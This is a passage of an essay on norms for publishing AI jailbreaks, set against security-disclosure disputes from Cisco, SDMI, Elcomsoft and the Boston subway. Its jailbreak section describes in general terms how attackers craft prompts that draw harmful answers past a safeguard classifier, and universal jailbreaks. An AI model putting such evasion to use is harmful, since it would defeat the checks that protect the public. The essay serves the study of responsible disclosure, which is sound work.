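# Norms for publicly presenting attacks on AI models, and what disputes over security disclosure teach about them

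## What it means to present an attack, and who has a stake in it

Many security researchers publicly present the flaws they find in computer systems, in conference talks, papers, blog posts and, more recently, on social media. Since the late 1980s, they have argued with the companies behind those systems about when such a presentation is acceptable and how much it may reveal. These arguments produced a set of mostly informal norms about whom to tell, how long to wait and what to leave out. People who attack AI models now face the same choices. They usually present a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and there is far less agreement about how to present one.

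A dispute from July 2005 shows what can go wrong. Michael Lynn, a researcher at the firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, how an attacker could take over routers from Cisco, the dominant manufacturer. ISS had intended to discuss the work there, but in early July ISS and Cisco decided against the talk. They later learned that a draft had gone into the conference materials anyway. According to Channel Insider, the companies wanted to give Cisco more time to make IOS, the routers' operating system, "immune" to attack. An ISS spokeswoman gave a different reason in InternetNews's *No Restraint at Black Hat*, saying that the work needed more research.

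Cisco threatened legal action. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher*, the company had workers tear 20 pages out of the printed programme and ordered the destruction of 2,000 CDs. Lynn resigned from ISS, went on stage under the title of another talk and asked, "Who wants to hear about Cisco?" By the next day he and the organisers had agreed to a permanent injunction that barred them from discussing the presentation further, but copies of it were soon online.

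Cisco said publicly that Lynn had disclosed no new vulnerability and had obtained his information illegally. It had a point about novelty, since eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn* reported that, according to Cisco, IOS releases since April had contained a fix. But Lynn added a method for exploiting this kind of bug. Black Hat's founder, Jeff Moss (2005), wrote in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward* that nobody before Lynn had proved that an attacker could reliably use one to take remote control of these routers.

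### Finding, reporting, announcing, showing

Much of the confusion in such disputes comes from treating four acts as one: finding a flaw, reporting it privately, announcing that it exists, and showing how it works. The Cisco dispute was over showing how the flaw worked, since the company had already fixed it and could accept people knowing that it had existed.

Finding a flaw doesn't put anyone at risk by itself, but it can breach a contract. Cisco complained that Lynn had violated its use agreement by unpacking its software, and someone who probes an AI model for harmful answers usually violates the developer's usage policy.

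Reporting a flaw privately gives the vendor (the company that makes or runs the product) a chance to fix it before the public learns of it. Other companies may also need the report, since they may build the same component into their own products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed such reports between finders and vendors since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

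Announcing that a flaw exists, without details, lets users take precautions and buyers reconsider. It also gives attackers a place to look, which makes rediscovery (the independent finding of the same flaw by someone else) more likely. LinuxSecurity (2005) described how, on the Saturday after Lynn's talk, half a dozen researchers at the neighbouring DEF CON convention sat around two Cisco routers, discussing how to compromise them. They called this the logical conclusion of Cisco's attempt at censorship. They had more to go on than a bare announcement, but they had also learned from the attempt to suppress the talk that the work was worth repeating.

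A researcher presenting an attack can play a video of it succeeding without explaining how it works, describe the weakness in general terms, or give the audience working code. A conference programme may list any of these as a "demonstration", though they carry very different risks.

### The vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. CERT/CC quotes definitions from NIST, the US standards agency, that cover weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in code. An *exploit* is code or a set of instructions that uses a vulnerability. A *proof of concept* is a minimal exploit meant to show that the vulnerability is real.

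*Full disclosure* means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. Many people used to call this "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* rejects that name as too vague, because it shifts attention from how to deal with the problem to who is good or bad. An *embargo* is an agreement among everyone who knows of a flaw to stay silent until a set date.

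Coordinated disclosure determines the order of events, but not how much detail is eventually published. CERT/CC's definition allows either full details or a limited version once the waiting period ends. Another version of the same page says that coordinated publication typically leaves out the proof of concept, to slow down anyone who wants to build an attack. Two researchers can therefore both follow the norm and wait equally long, but present quite different amounts of detail.

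### Who gains and who loses

Publicizing an attack can help the finder's career, but it can also lead to a lawsuit. Lynn, who had given up his job to speak, ended his talk by directing the audience to his résumé and asking for work. He also told them that he expected Cisco and ISS to sue him. Ahead of Black Hat in August 2026, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) was still offering its attorneys' help to people with legal concerns about an upcoming talk.

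A finder with an employer must satisfy that employer too. A security firm can win customers with a striking talk, but it also needs to get along with the vendors whose products it studies. Schneier quoted an engineer from the audience who thought ISS had shown its customers that it would give way to companies like Cisco or Microsoft. Academic employers also intervene. eWeek's *Black Hat Pulls Talk on Breaking Tor Privacy Network* (2014) reported that lawyers for Carnegie Mellon and its Software Engineering Institute had Black Hat withdraw a researcher's talk on unmasking users of Tor, an anonymity network. The institute houses CERT/CC, so even an organisation with decades of disclosure experience can have its own reasons to stop a presentation.

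The vendor faces bad press and a rush to fix the flaw. CERT/CC's guide compares the reaction of companies new to the process to the stages of grief, from denial through anger and bargaining to acceptance. The vendor may also face legal exposure. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, cite legal scholars' warning that a company which documents its model's risks creates a record that plaintiffs could use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that a developer has some incentive to leave a report unanswered. Publicity can also reflect well on a vendor. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate* tells companies worried about a long public list of flaws that prompt and consistent responses reveal more about their security than the length of the list does.

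Users need the information most, but they also suffer if attackers act on it before they do. After Lynn's talk, Joseph Klein, a security analyst at Honeywell, was furious that Cisco had been unwilling to disclose the bug in unpatched routers, and he spoke of a possible class action. Moss wrote in November that owners had patched thousands of routers since the presentation and would not have done so without it. He was defending his own conference and gave no source for the number, but it is believable that the talk prompted patching, because a fix had been available for months and many people install fixes only when something frightens them. He added that many more routers still needed patching. For the owners of those routers, the talk had so far only increased the number of people who knew how to attack their equipment.

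Conference organisers depend on a reputation for new and uncensored material. Moss asked how anyone could judge risks "if content is neutered". After more than three months of dealing with lawyers, he still said Black Hat would not change how it chose speakers, because it had no practical way to stop them from departing from their printed slides on stage.

Attackers gain from any detail that saves them work, as long as the affected systems remain vulnerable. They lose when publicity leads to repairs, especially if they had already found the flaw and were secretly using it.

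Governments have several interests in disclosure because they run vulnerable systems and also investigate people who break into them. In 2005, FBI agents were reportedly asking questions on the conference floor while Klein was helping to arrange a meeting where government IT staff could hear from Lynn directly. Intelligence services may also prefer that some flaws stay secret, but the stated US position favours disclosure. In a 2026 post on its safeguards, the AI developer Anthropic quoted the government's view that responsible disclosure serves the national interest in "the vast majority of cases".

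### What a jailbreak is

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Some of what it learns is dangerous, such as how to write malicious software or how certain weapons work. Developers therefore train the model further, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and for answering ordinary ones helpfully. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not reliably remove the dangerous knowledge, so a request in an unusual form can still bring it out.

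Because training alone doesn't prevent every harmful answer, some developers add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate AI system that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The developer decides how strict the classifier should be. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", so a cybersecurity request must look very clearly safe to get through. As a result, the classifier also blocks many innocent requests. Anthropic also limits who gets access and reviews usage afterward. A jailbreaker therefore has to find wording that gets a harmful answer from the model but looks harmless to the classifier.

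A *narrow* jailbreak works for one task or a small group of them. Anthropic used the term in June 2026 for a technique that had alarmed the US government. The company's statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A *universal* jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so its user does not need a new trick for each question. This matters most for projects with many steps, where a single refusal could halt the work. Universal jailbreaks are not especially rare. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

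Besides breadth, Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The comparison with existing tools can determine the rating. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. If this had happened in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

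Defences are improving. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk on FAR.AI's site, credited the gains mainly to developers' effort and investment. The speaker also said that robustness varies a lot between providers and subject areas. The speaker's team had spent two years attacking safeguards and had answered each advance with more elaborate attacks, a pattern it expected to continue.

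### The case for publicity and the case for silence

Advocates of publicity argue that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves by installing a fix, switching a feature off or buying something else. They also argue that publicity pushes vendors to act. Schneier argues that a company has no incentive to improve its security if it can suppress news of its flaws. Advocates also say that publication lets other people check a claim and learn from it, so defenders can look for the same weakness elsewhere.

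The argument for keeping an attack secret is that publishing it also informs attackers. CERT/CC points out that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others can use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it, and blocking it doesn't take back what they have collected. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

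These arguments support different acts. A user who wants to install a patch needs an announcement and has little use for an exploit. The prospect of publication can be enough to put pressure on a vendor. Only checking the claim and learning from the attack require someone to show how it works, which is also what helps attackers most. This is a reason to announce flaws but withhold methods, as many researchers do. However, a vendor can dismiss a claim that no outsider can test. Before Lynn's work, people could reasonably doubt that this kind of bug gave an attacker control of a Cisco router.

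In 2005, Schneier thought full disclosure was good for society, but he supported guidelines that give vendors a head start and advised companies to assume that some researchers would ignore those guidelines. Two decades later, Anthropic endorses the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly publishing software vulnerabilities does more good than harm. Yet its draft severity scale gives a public jailbreak the maximum score for discoverability and gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. This scoring fairly reflects what attackers can get hold of, but it also gives developers a ready argument against any public demonstration.

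Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt coordinated disclosure much as it is practised in software, with a limited embargo followed by publication. CERT/CC is more cautious about whether its own model transfers to AI. It notes in its guide that coordination normally relies on the vendor being best placed to fix the problem, which may not be true of some flaws in AI systems. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, add that reported flaws are harder to judge when a model's behaviour is probabilistic. It is therefore unsettled which norms from the software disputes hold for public demonstrations of jailbreaks, which need changing, and which fail.

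## 1988 to 2002: from private reporting to full disclosure, and the first legal threats

The earliest norm for reporting software flaws was to tell the vendor privately and keep quiet until a fix was out. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-spreading program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and administrators had no central place to share what they were learning about it. In response, DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon called CERT/CC. People also began reporting software flaws to the centre. As Schneier recounted in *Crypto-Gram* (2001), CERT/CC verified each report, alerted the vendor, and published the details once a fix was available.

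Researchers came to distrust this arrangement because it gave vendors no reason to hurry. CERT/CC stayed silent until the vendor acted, so a vendor could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. Schneier wrote that many flaws went unfixed for years, that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and that researchers who announced a flaw without details still faced smear campaigns. He was arguing for full disclosure and gave no figures, but CERT/CC's later policy supports his view of the incentives. By 2001 it was giving vendors 45 days, an early form of the fixed deadline.

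Full disclosure developed on mailing lists. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, where anyone could post the details of a flaw, often with an exploit, and administrators, vendors and attackers all read them at the same time. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, published its own findings with working demonstrations. With its slogan, "Making the theoretical practical", L0pht mocked vendors who dismissed reported flaws as theoretical. The group also wrote L0phtCrack, a program for recovering weak passwords. Schneier noted that it began as a hacker's tool, while a later version was sold to administrators for testing their own networks. He thought the difference between hackers' tools and administrators' tools was sometimes "merely marketing".

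By 2001 Schneier believed that full disclosure had led the industry to fix flaws quickly instead of belittling them, and that far fewer flaws first became known through attacks. He based this on his experience as a practitioner, not on measurements. Companies also moved much of their business online in those years, which gave them other reasons to care about security.

### Culp's essay and the replies

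Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the new norm in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001). By "information anarchy" he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a flaw without regard for how people might use them. He cited five worms (self-spreading malicious programs) that had hit networks over the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited flaws for which someone had already published such instructions. In some cases the worm's author had kept the published file names and exploit code.

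Culp then disputed the benefits that supporters claimed for full disclosure. He argued that administrators need a patch or a workaround but don't have to understand the attack, just as someone can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also said that published exploits had not scared people into patching, since few users had installed the fixes that vendors issued as much as a year before the worms struck. In response to the claim that disclosure puts useful pressure on vendors, he warned that if openness inevitably led to attacks, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers". He wanted researchers to work with the vendor while it prepared a patch, and then to publish only which products had the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves.

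Large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). The eWeek editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

Culp had compared publishing exploits with yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there was in fact a fire. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes an automatic exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero because many people don't install patches. He called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Culp hoped to shrink it by limiting how many people knew of the flaw. Schneier thought it better to force an early repair, since attackers sometimes know of a flaw for months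 or years before the vendor does.

Schneier also defended publishing the details, including code, because vendors could otherwise dismiss a flaw as unreal or theoretical. He thought outsiders could check that a patch worked only with demonstration code. But he conceded several points to Culp. He thought distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

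The worms Culp cites support a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. Fixes had been available well before the worms appeared, so a rule against publishing before the patch would not have stopped them. But the worms are quite strong evidence about how much detail to publish, because the copied code shows that published exploits saved the attackers work. Schneier's argument about vendors' denials is also weaker after a patch, because by then the vendor has admitted the flaw. A small demonstration is then often enough for testing the patch and learning from the attack.

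### How section 1201 could reach a talk

While researchers and vendors argued about how to disclose flaws, a new US law gave some companies a way to threaten speakers with legal action. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to protect copyrighted works in digital form. Section 1201 bans breaking a technical lock that controls access to a work. It separately bans supplying the means to break such a lock, or one that prevents copying.

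The ban on supply covers anyone who offers the public a "technology" that is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed by the supplier for circumvention. A copyright owner or other injured party can sue. Section 1204 makes the violation a crime if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

Congress did not mention conference talks in these provisions. But if a paper explains a method precisely enough for readers to remove a lock, a lawyer can argue that the paper is a means of circumvention and that its author is supplying it. A conference that charges for admission or sells its proceedings might then be supplying it for gain. The Act has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but a researcher could usually rely on them only after being sued or prosecuted. US regulators did not grant exemptions for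 security research until later.

### Felten and the music watermarks

The first big test of this argument involved researchers invited by the industry to attack its technology. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of more than 180 companies and organisations, asked the public to break six technologies for protecting digital music. Four were watermarks, inaudible signals embedded in a recording. For each watermark, entrants could download one piece of music with and without it, and a second piece only with it. They had to remove the watermark from the second piece without spoiling the sound, then upload the result to an automatic checker.

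SDMI offered up to $10,000 for each successful attack, but winners had to sign over their rights to the work and promise not to disclose the details. The prize resembled a modern bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws on the operator's terms. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues refused the money and signed nothing further, as the rules allowed. In the complaint EFF (2001) later filed for them, they said the checker had confirmed their success against all four watermarks. The defendants disputed that the attacks had succeeded.

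The Information Hiding Workshop, an academic meeting scheduled for April 2001 in Pittsburgh, accepted the team's paper after peer review. Felten sent a copy to Verance, a company whose watermark was already used on DVD-Audio discs. Its technology chief, Joseph Winograd, replied that the paper gave "unnecessarily detailed information", such as frequencies and other measurements. He thought these details would help people remove watermarks without adding to the paper's academic value.

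Three days later, on 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim wrote to Felten. Oppenheim was a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and the secretary of SDMI. In his letter, soon posted online as *RIAA Challenges SDMI Attack* (2001), he argued that SDMI had permitted entrants to attack its sample files but not to publish what they learned. Publication, he wrote, "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA. He asked Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He also sent the letter to the workshop's programme chair, to the commander of the naval laboratory where the chair worked, and to Princeton's general counsel.

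In talks with Verance, Winograd first said that minor changes would be enough, then asked for 25 changes, including the removal of entire diagrams. More than half concerned technologies that the team presumed belonged to Verance's competitors. The company with the most to lose was deciding what to cut, while the team faced the threat of a lawsuit. A request to leave out a few numbers would have been reasonable, and many researchers now omit such details unasked.

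The organisers also worried about their own liability. In a court declaration published by EFF (2001), a member of the programme committee quoted an email from the programme chair, Ira Moskowitz, who thought that he and the general chair, John McHugh of CERT/CC, might be the only ones "on the hook". On 19 April Moskowitz announced that the talk could go ahead only if every interested party agreed. McHugh (2001), in *Declaration of John McHugh*, wrote that this in effect gave the industry a veto. On 24 April the committee overruled Moskowitz and restored Felten's original slot. Ross Anderson, who had founded the workshop series, explained that the committee could judge papers on technical grounds but had no authority to make legal judgments about them. Carnegie Mellon did not obstruct the talk.

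Felten withdrew anyway. On 26 April, when he was due to give the talk, he read a statement to the press. Salon (2001) quoted his explanation that litigation is "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain", whatever the merits of the other side's case. The threat stopped the talk without a lawsuit, even though the organisers had stood up to it, because a conference can't take on the legal risk of a speaker, or of the speaker's co-authors and employer. By then an anonymous source had put the paper online with Oppenheim's letter, so the withdrawal did little to keep the method secret.

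On 6 June the team sued, joined by USENIX, which had accepted the paper for its security conference. They asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that publication was lawful and that applying the DMCA to scientific speech violated the First Amendment. Cary Sherman (2001), in *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman*, called the suit "inexplicable", since the RIAA had said repeatedly that it did not intend to sue. On 21 June lawyers for the RIAA (2001) told the judge that neither it nor SDMI would sue over the papers named in the complaint. The team presented its work at USENIX Security in Washington that August, and nobody took action against it.

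The same promise led Judge Garrett Brown to dismiss the researchers' case on 28 November for lack of a live dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001). He reasoned that the defendants did not object to the existing papers and that nobody could know what future ones would contain. He likened the researchers to "modern day Don Quixotes" who felt threatened by windmills. He did not decide whether section 1201 can cover a research paper, or whether the Constitution would allow it to.

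The U.S. Department of Justice (2001) came closer to answering in a brief filed that month, which argued that "primarily designed" refers to the creator's purpose. On this reading, a program that can remove a lock is not "primarily designed" to do so if its author wrote it to advance research. This would protect most academic talks. But the department added in a footnote that academic work was not automatically immune and that it could still judge anyone's actual purpose for itself.

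The harder case was a program called Tiny Warp, which the team had submitted to the court under seal. The team's lawyer told Brown that the DMCA "absolutely proscribes" publishing it. The defendants had not threatened to sue over the program, so Brown did not rule on it either. In February 2002 the team decided not to appeal. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), Felten would have preferred an enforceable ruling but chose to take the government and the industry at their word.

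### Sklyarov and Elcomsoft

In July 2001, while Felten's suit was pending, FBI agents in Las Vegas arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a 26-year-old Russian programmer. He had just given a talk at DEF CON about weaknesses in e-book protection, so the arrest looked to many people like punishment for speaking.

The charge against Sklyarov concerned a program that his employer, the Moscow company Elcomsoft, sold for removing the restrictions on Adobe e-books. Publishers Weekly reported in *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002) that the program sold for $99 and that the arrest followed complaints from Adobe. In the indictment, which EFF summarised, prosecutors alleged that Sklyarov and Elcomsoft had conspired to traffic in a circumvention tool "for commercial advantage and private financial gain", a charge they could have brought even if he had never given a talk.

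Judge Brown thought the difference between Sklyarov and Felten's team was "night and day", because the researchers had not sold anything. Their lawyer was less sure what counted as publishing for gain. *Scientific American*, which paid its authors, had invited Felten to write an article, and even that might have qualified.

Prosecutors dropped the charges against Sklyarov in December 2001 in exchange for his testimony in Elcomsoft's trial (Hoppin, *Feds Drop Case Against Russian*, 2001). On 17 December 2002, a federal jury in San Jose acquitted the company on all counts (EFF, *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case*, 2002). The jury found that the government had not proved a wilful violation (E-Commerce Times, *Russian Firm Acquitted in Landmark DMCA Case*). The judge had told jurors that merely offering a product that could violate copyrights was not enough to convict.

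According to Out-Law News, Elcomsoft's acquittal did not bind future prosecutions, and one of the prosecutors took comfort in the judge's ruling that the DMCA was constitutional. The trial also left the legality of conference talks unsettled, because the prosecutors had never charged anyone with giving one.

Other researchers were already changing their plans for fear of legal action. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson had found a way to recover the master key of HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video. Anyone with that key could decrypt any HDCP signal. Ferguson (2001) told the court in Felten's case that he was withholding a paper he had planned to submit to a workshop in Philadelphia, citing Sklyarov's arrest and the threats to Felten. Intel called the break "theoretical", according to Schneier, who pointed out that a prospective buyer now had to trust either Intel or Ferguson. EFF's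 *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* lists a declaration by Alan Cox of the software company Red Hat, who was unwilling to serve on a USENIX programme committee for fear of prosecution. McHugh wrote that people planning the next Information Hiding Workshop generally agreed that the United States might not be a suitable place to hold it.

The Department of Justice had dismissed such fears. Felten's team had published some material while withholding other material that was much the same, and the Department did not think frightened people would do that. This was a fair point about Felten's team, which by then had a promise from the industry, but it does not apply to Ferguson, who had no such promise and kept his paper to himself.

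### Hewlett-Packard and SnoSoft

In 2002 Hewlett-Packard (HP) invoked the DMCA, a copyright law, over a security flaw in Tru64, its version of the Unix operating system. That July a researcher linked to SnoSoft, a small security group, publicly posted an exploit that let an ordinary user take full control of a Tru64 machine. An HP vice president wrote to SnoSoft that it could face fines of up to $500,000 and its members up to five years in prison under the DMCA and the federal computer crime law.

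Unlike Oppenheim, HP could point to working code, but it stretched section 1201 much further. An operating system's permissions control access to every file on a computer, whether or not copyright matters to anyone involved. If bypassing them counted as circumventing a copyright lock, the DMCA could cover a large share of the exploits on Bugtraq. After an outcry, HP backed down within days and said it would not use the DMCA to stifle research, and no court ever ruled on its theory.

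## 2003 to 2015: lawsuits and vendor pressure against conference talks

After Hewlett-Packard backed down in 2002, companies that wanted to stop a talk mostly turned to laws other than the DMCA, such as trade secret, patent and computer crime law. They often argued that the speaker had obtained the information wrongfully, so they did not have to argue that the public was better off without it. In several cases no court had to rule, because the speaker's own employer cancelled the talk.

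### Blackboard and the campus cards

Blackboard ran a card network on more than 200 US campuses, where students used the cards to open doors, do laundry and buy drinks. Billy Hoffman, a student at Georgia Tech, opened a card reader in a dormitory laundry room and worked out how to make the system give free washes. He and Virgil Griffith of the University of Alabama planned to present the system's weaknesses in April 2003 at Interz0ne, a hacker convention in Atlanta.

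Blackboard first sent the organisers a letter that hinted at a DMCA violation, then obtained a temporary restraining order from a Georgia court. The students learned of the order moments before they were to speak, according to Salon's *The copyright cops strike again* (2003). The DMCA was no longer at issue by then. *Court blocks security conference talk* (Borland, 2003) reported that the order rested largely on anti-hacking laws and Georgia's trade secrets act. Blackboard argued that Hoffman had learned about the system by breaking into its equipment, so the court should stop him from publishing the results. It also called the talk commercial speech, which US law protects less strongly, because the students were a "small competitor". That argument was weak, although a rival card company had paid Hoffman to attend a trade show the month before.

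The order came too late to keep the attack secret, because Hoffman had described it the previous year in *2600*, a hacker magazine, and had spoken about it at several conventions. According to *Blackboard Gets Gag Order Against Smart-Card Hackers* (Reddy, 2003), a Blackboard vice president said the company was worried about the system's reputation and not really about its security. However, the company also claimed that Hoffman had threatened to give away code that would let any computer imitate its equipment.

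In July the students settled. They apologised for any appearance of improper conduct, agreed to 40 hours of community service each, and stated under penalty of perjury that they had never built such a device or distributed plans for one. The settlement ended their research as well as their talk, because its terms, which SecureIDNews (2003) printed, allowed them to use Blackboard's system only for "routine" transactions and excluded any transaction meant to find out how it worked.

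### Lynn, ISS and Cisco

Unlike Blackboard's opponents, who were students, Lynn had an employer, ISS, that had asked for his research. He told Zetter (2005), in *Router Flaw Is a Ticking Bomb*, that Cisco had insisted nobody could run their own code on its routers, and that ISS managers had told him to prove Cisco wrong. ISS submitted the talk to Black Hat, and its chief executive praised the work about a week before the company changed its mind. ISS then told Lynn to remove every mention of reverse engineering (working out how a product works by taking it apart) or cancel the talk, and said it would fire him if he did neither. Lynn did not think Cisco had threatened to sue ISS, but suspected the companies had exchanged favours.

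Lynn had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. But Moss also wrote that the presentation had passed ISS's internal marketing review three times, which makes a late discovery of technical problems hard to believe.

After Lynn resigned and gave his talk, ISS and Cisco sued him and Black Hat. His lawyer described the claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (Granick, 2005). ISS claimed copyright in the slides and said Lynn had breached his non-disclosure agreement. Cisco claimed copyright in the code snippets he had shown and said that what he learned by reverse engineering its software was a trade secret. California's trade secret law treats reverse engineering as a proper way to obtain information, so Cisco relied on its licence agreement, which prohibited it. Granick thought that violating the licence was at most a breach of contract. The parties settled within 24 hours,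 so no judge ruled on the argument. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco said it was "gratified with the court's actions", but the court had only approved the settlement.

The two sides differed fairly narrowly over how much detail to present. Lynn had left out his exploit, and according to Granick, Cisco employees who vetted the material could not build one from it. Cisco said it and ISS had prepared an alternative talk that covered the flaw without Cisco's code or any "pointers" that might help an attacker. Black Hat refused to let the companies give that talk because it had awarded the slot to Lynn.

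Cisco and ISS did little to keep the material secret by trying to suppress it. After having the pages torn out, they also had Black Hat's remaining copies of the slides wiped, but other copies were already online. The day after the talk, Cisco promised customers a security advisory within a day. This largely addressed Lynn's main complaint, that Cisco had shipped its fix without telling customers why they needed it.

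### HID's patents

In February 2007, workers again tore pages out of a Black Hat conference programme. Chris Paget of IOActive, a small Seattle consulting firm, had planned to show at the Washington event how to copy proximity cards, which open office doors. HID, a large manufacturer, sold cards that did not encrypt their access codes, so a device made from about $20 of parts could read a code, store it and replay it to the door.

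HID told IOActive that the talk would infringe two of its patents on reading such cards. This was an odd basis for keeping something quiet, because patents are public, and Paget said HID's contained everything needed to build the copying device. HID could plausibly object to someone building or using the device, but hardly to someone describing it. IOActive still cancelled after all-night negotiations failed. Its chief executive, Josh Pennell, said in Computerwoche's *Lawsuits, patent claims silence talk* that a company with HID's resources could find grounds to sue over almost anything. According to Route Fifty's *Sue the messenger*, HID denied making a threat and said it had only made IOActive aware of the patent.

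Black Hat recalled the CDs and held a discussion of the issue led by a representative of the ACLU, a civil liberties group. IOActive withheld Paget's schematics and source code, which he had planned to give the audience. The weakness was already known, since HID had noted in its own literature that proximity cards lacked encryption. An HID spokeswoman acknowledged this but said Paget was exaggerating the risk and would endanger customers by showing how to copy the cards. She had a point about the code, because releasing it would have saved an intruder some work. Moss was more worried about who would still be able to speak, and told Route Fifty that he didn't want speakers only from companies "with big legal teams".

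### The Boston subway

In August 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) argued that a talk could itself be a computer crime. This was a more direct argument than a patent or trade secret claim, which requires some property to protect.

Three MIT students, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, had found that Boston's paper subway ticket stored its value on a magnetic stripe, so anyone with a cheap stripe writer could load it with up to $655.36. They also studied the plastic CharlieCard. In their DEF CON listing, which began "Want free subway rides for life?", they promised live demonstrations and several free tools.

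The students gave the MBTA very little notice of their talk. Four of them had found the ticket flaw in a spring course and three went on to prepare the talk, but nobody told the authority until the end of July. According to The Tech's *MBTA Sues Three Students to Stop Speech on Subway Vulnerabilities* (2008), they asked their professor, Ronald Rivest, in late July to help them contact the MBTA, and he reached it on 31 July, ten days before the talk. A vendor's employee had alerted the authority to the conference listing the day before. In early August the students met a transit police detective and an FBI agent. They promised a written summary of the flaws, said their talk would leave out details others would need to repeat the attack, and left thinking the matter was settled.

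The MBTA sued the students and MIT on Friday, 8 August, two days before the talk, accusing MIT of failing to teach its students to disclose flaws responsibly. The MBTA told the court that the students had agreed to hand over their slides that Friday, then refused on their lawyers' advice, and didn't send them until 4:38 on Saturday morning. Given the tools advertised for the talk, the MBTA had some reason to doubt that the students would withhold details.

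On Saturday Judge Douglas Woodlock barred the students from giving out any information that would materially help someone attack the fare system, and they cancelled their talk. Woodlock accepted that a conference talk could count as "transmission" of a program under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal computer crime law.

By then DEF CON had given the slides to every attendee. The MBTA also attached the slides and the students' confidential report to its public court filings, and within days people were sharing them online. *MIT Presentation on Subway Hack Leaks Out* (Wilson, 2008) noted that the filings contained more detail than the students had planned to present. The MBTA then asked the court to limit its order to non-public information. According to another article in The Tech (2008), the MBTA's spokesman called the published material harmless, although it explained how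 to ride for free.

On 19 August, nine days after the students' slot had passed, a second judge, George O'Toole, lifted the order and refused to extend it for the five months the MBTA wanted for repairs. Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014) reports that he read the statute as covering technical transmissions to computers, so discussing security with an audience probably fell outside it. He also doubted that the MBTA had shown the required $5,000 in losses. He did not rely on the First Amendment, so the ruling gave speakers weaker support than many of them had hoped.

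The students never put their software online, and a 30-page report they later gave the MBTA stayed sealed. In October the parties agreed to dismiss the claims against the students, and by December the students were working with the MBTA on its security. Phil Zimmermann, a security expert, told The Tech that he would have given the MBTA more time, as researchers usually do with hardware. Dan Kaminsky, who had coordinated a secret repair of the internet's naming system that year, agreed that the students could have handled it better, but he thought the MBTA should simply have asked them to wait.

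### The Mifare chip

The CharlieCard used the Mifare Classic chip, the subject of a European lawsuit that same summer. NXP, a Dutch company formerly part of Philips, had sold about a billion chips of this type since 1995 for transit cards and building passes. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen, led by Bart Jacobs, found weaknesses in the chip's encryption that let an attacker clone cards.

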